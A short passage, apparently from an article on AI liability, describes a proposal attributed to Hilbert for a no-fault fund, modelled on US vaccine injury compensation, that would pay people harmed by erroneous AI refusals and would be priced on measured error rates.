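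To fill such gaps, Hilbert looks to existing schemes, including those for vaccines. In the United States, a small tax on each dose funds compensation for people injured by vaccines, who don't have to prove fault. A similar fund for AI decisions could pay claimants whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. At a 2% error rate and $5,000 per wrongful refusal, it would need about $100 from each refusal that nobody reviewed. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors, it would need only $40 per refusal. Unlike a flat levy, one based on measured errors would give the insurer a reason to hire those reviewers.
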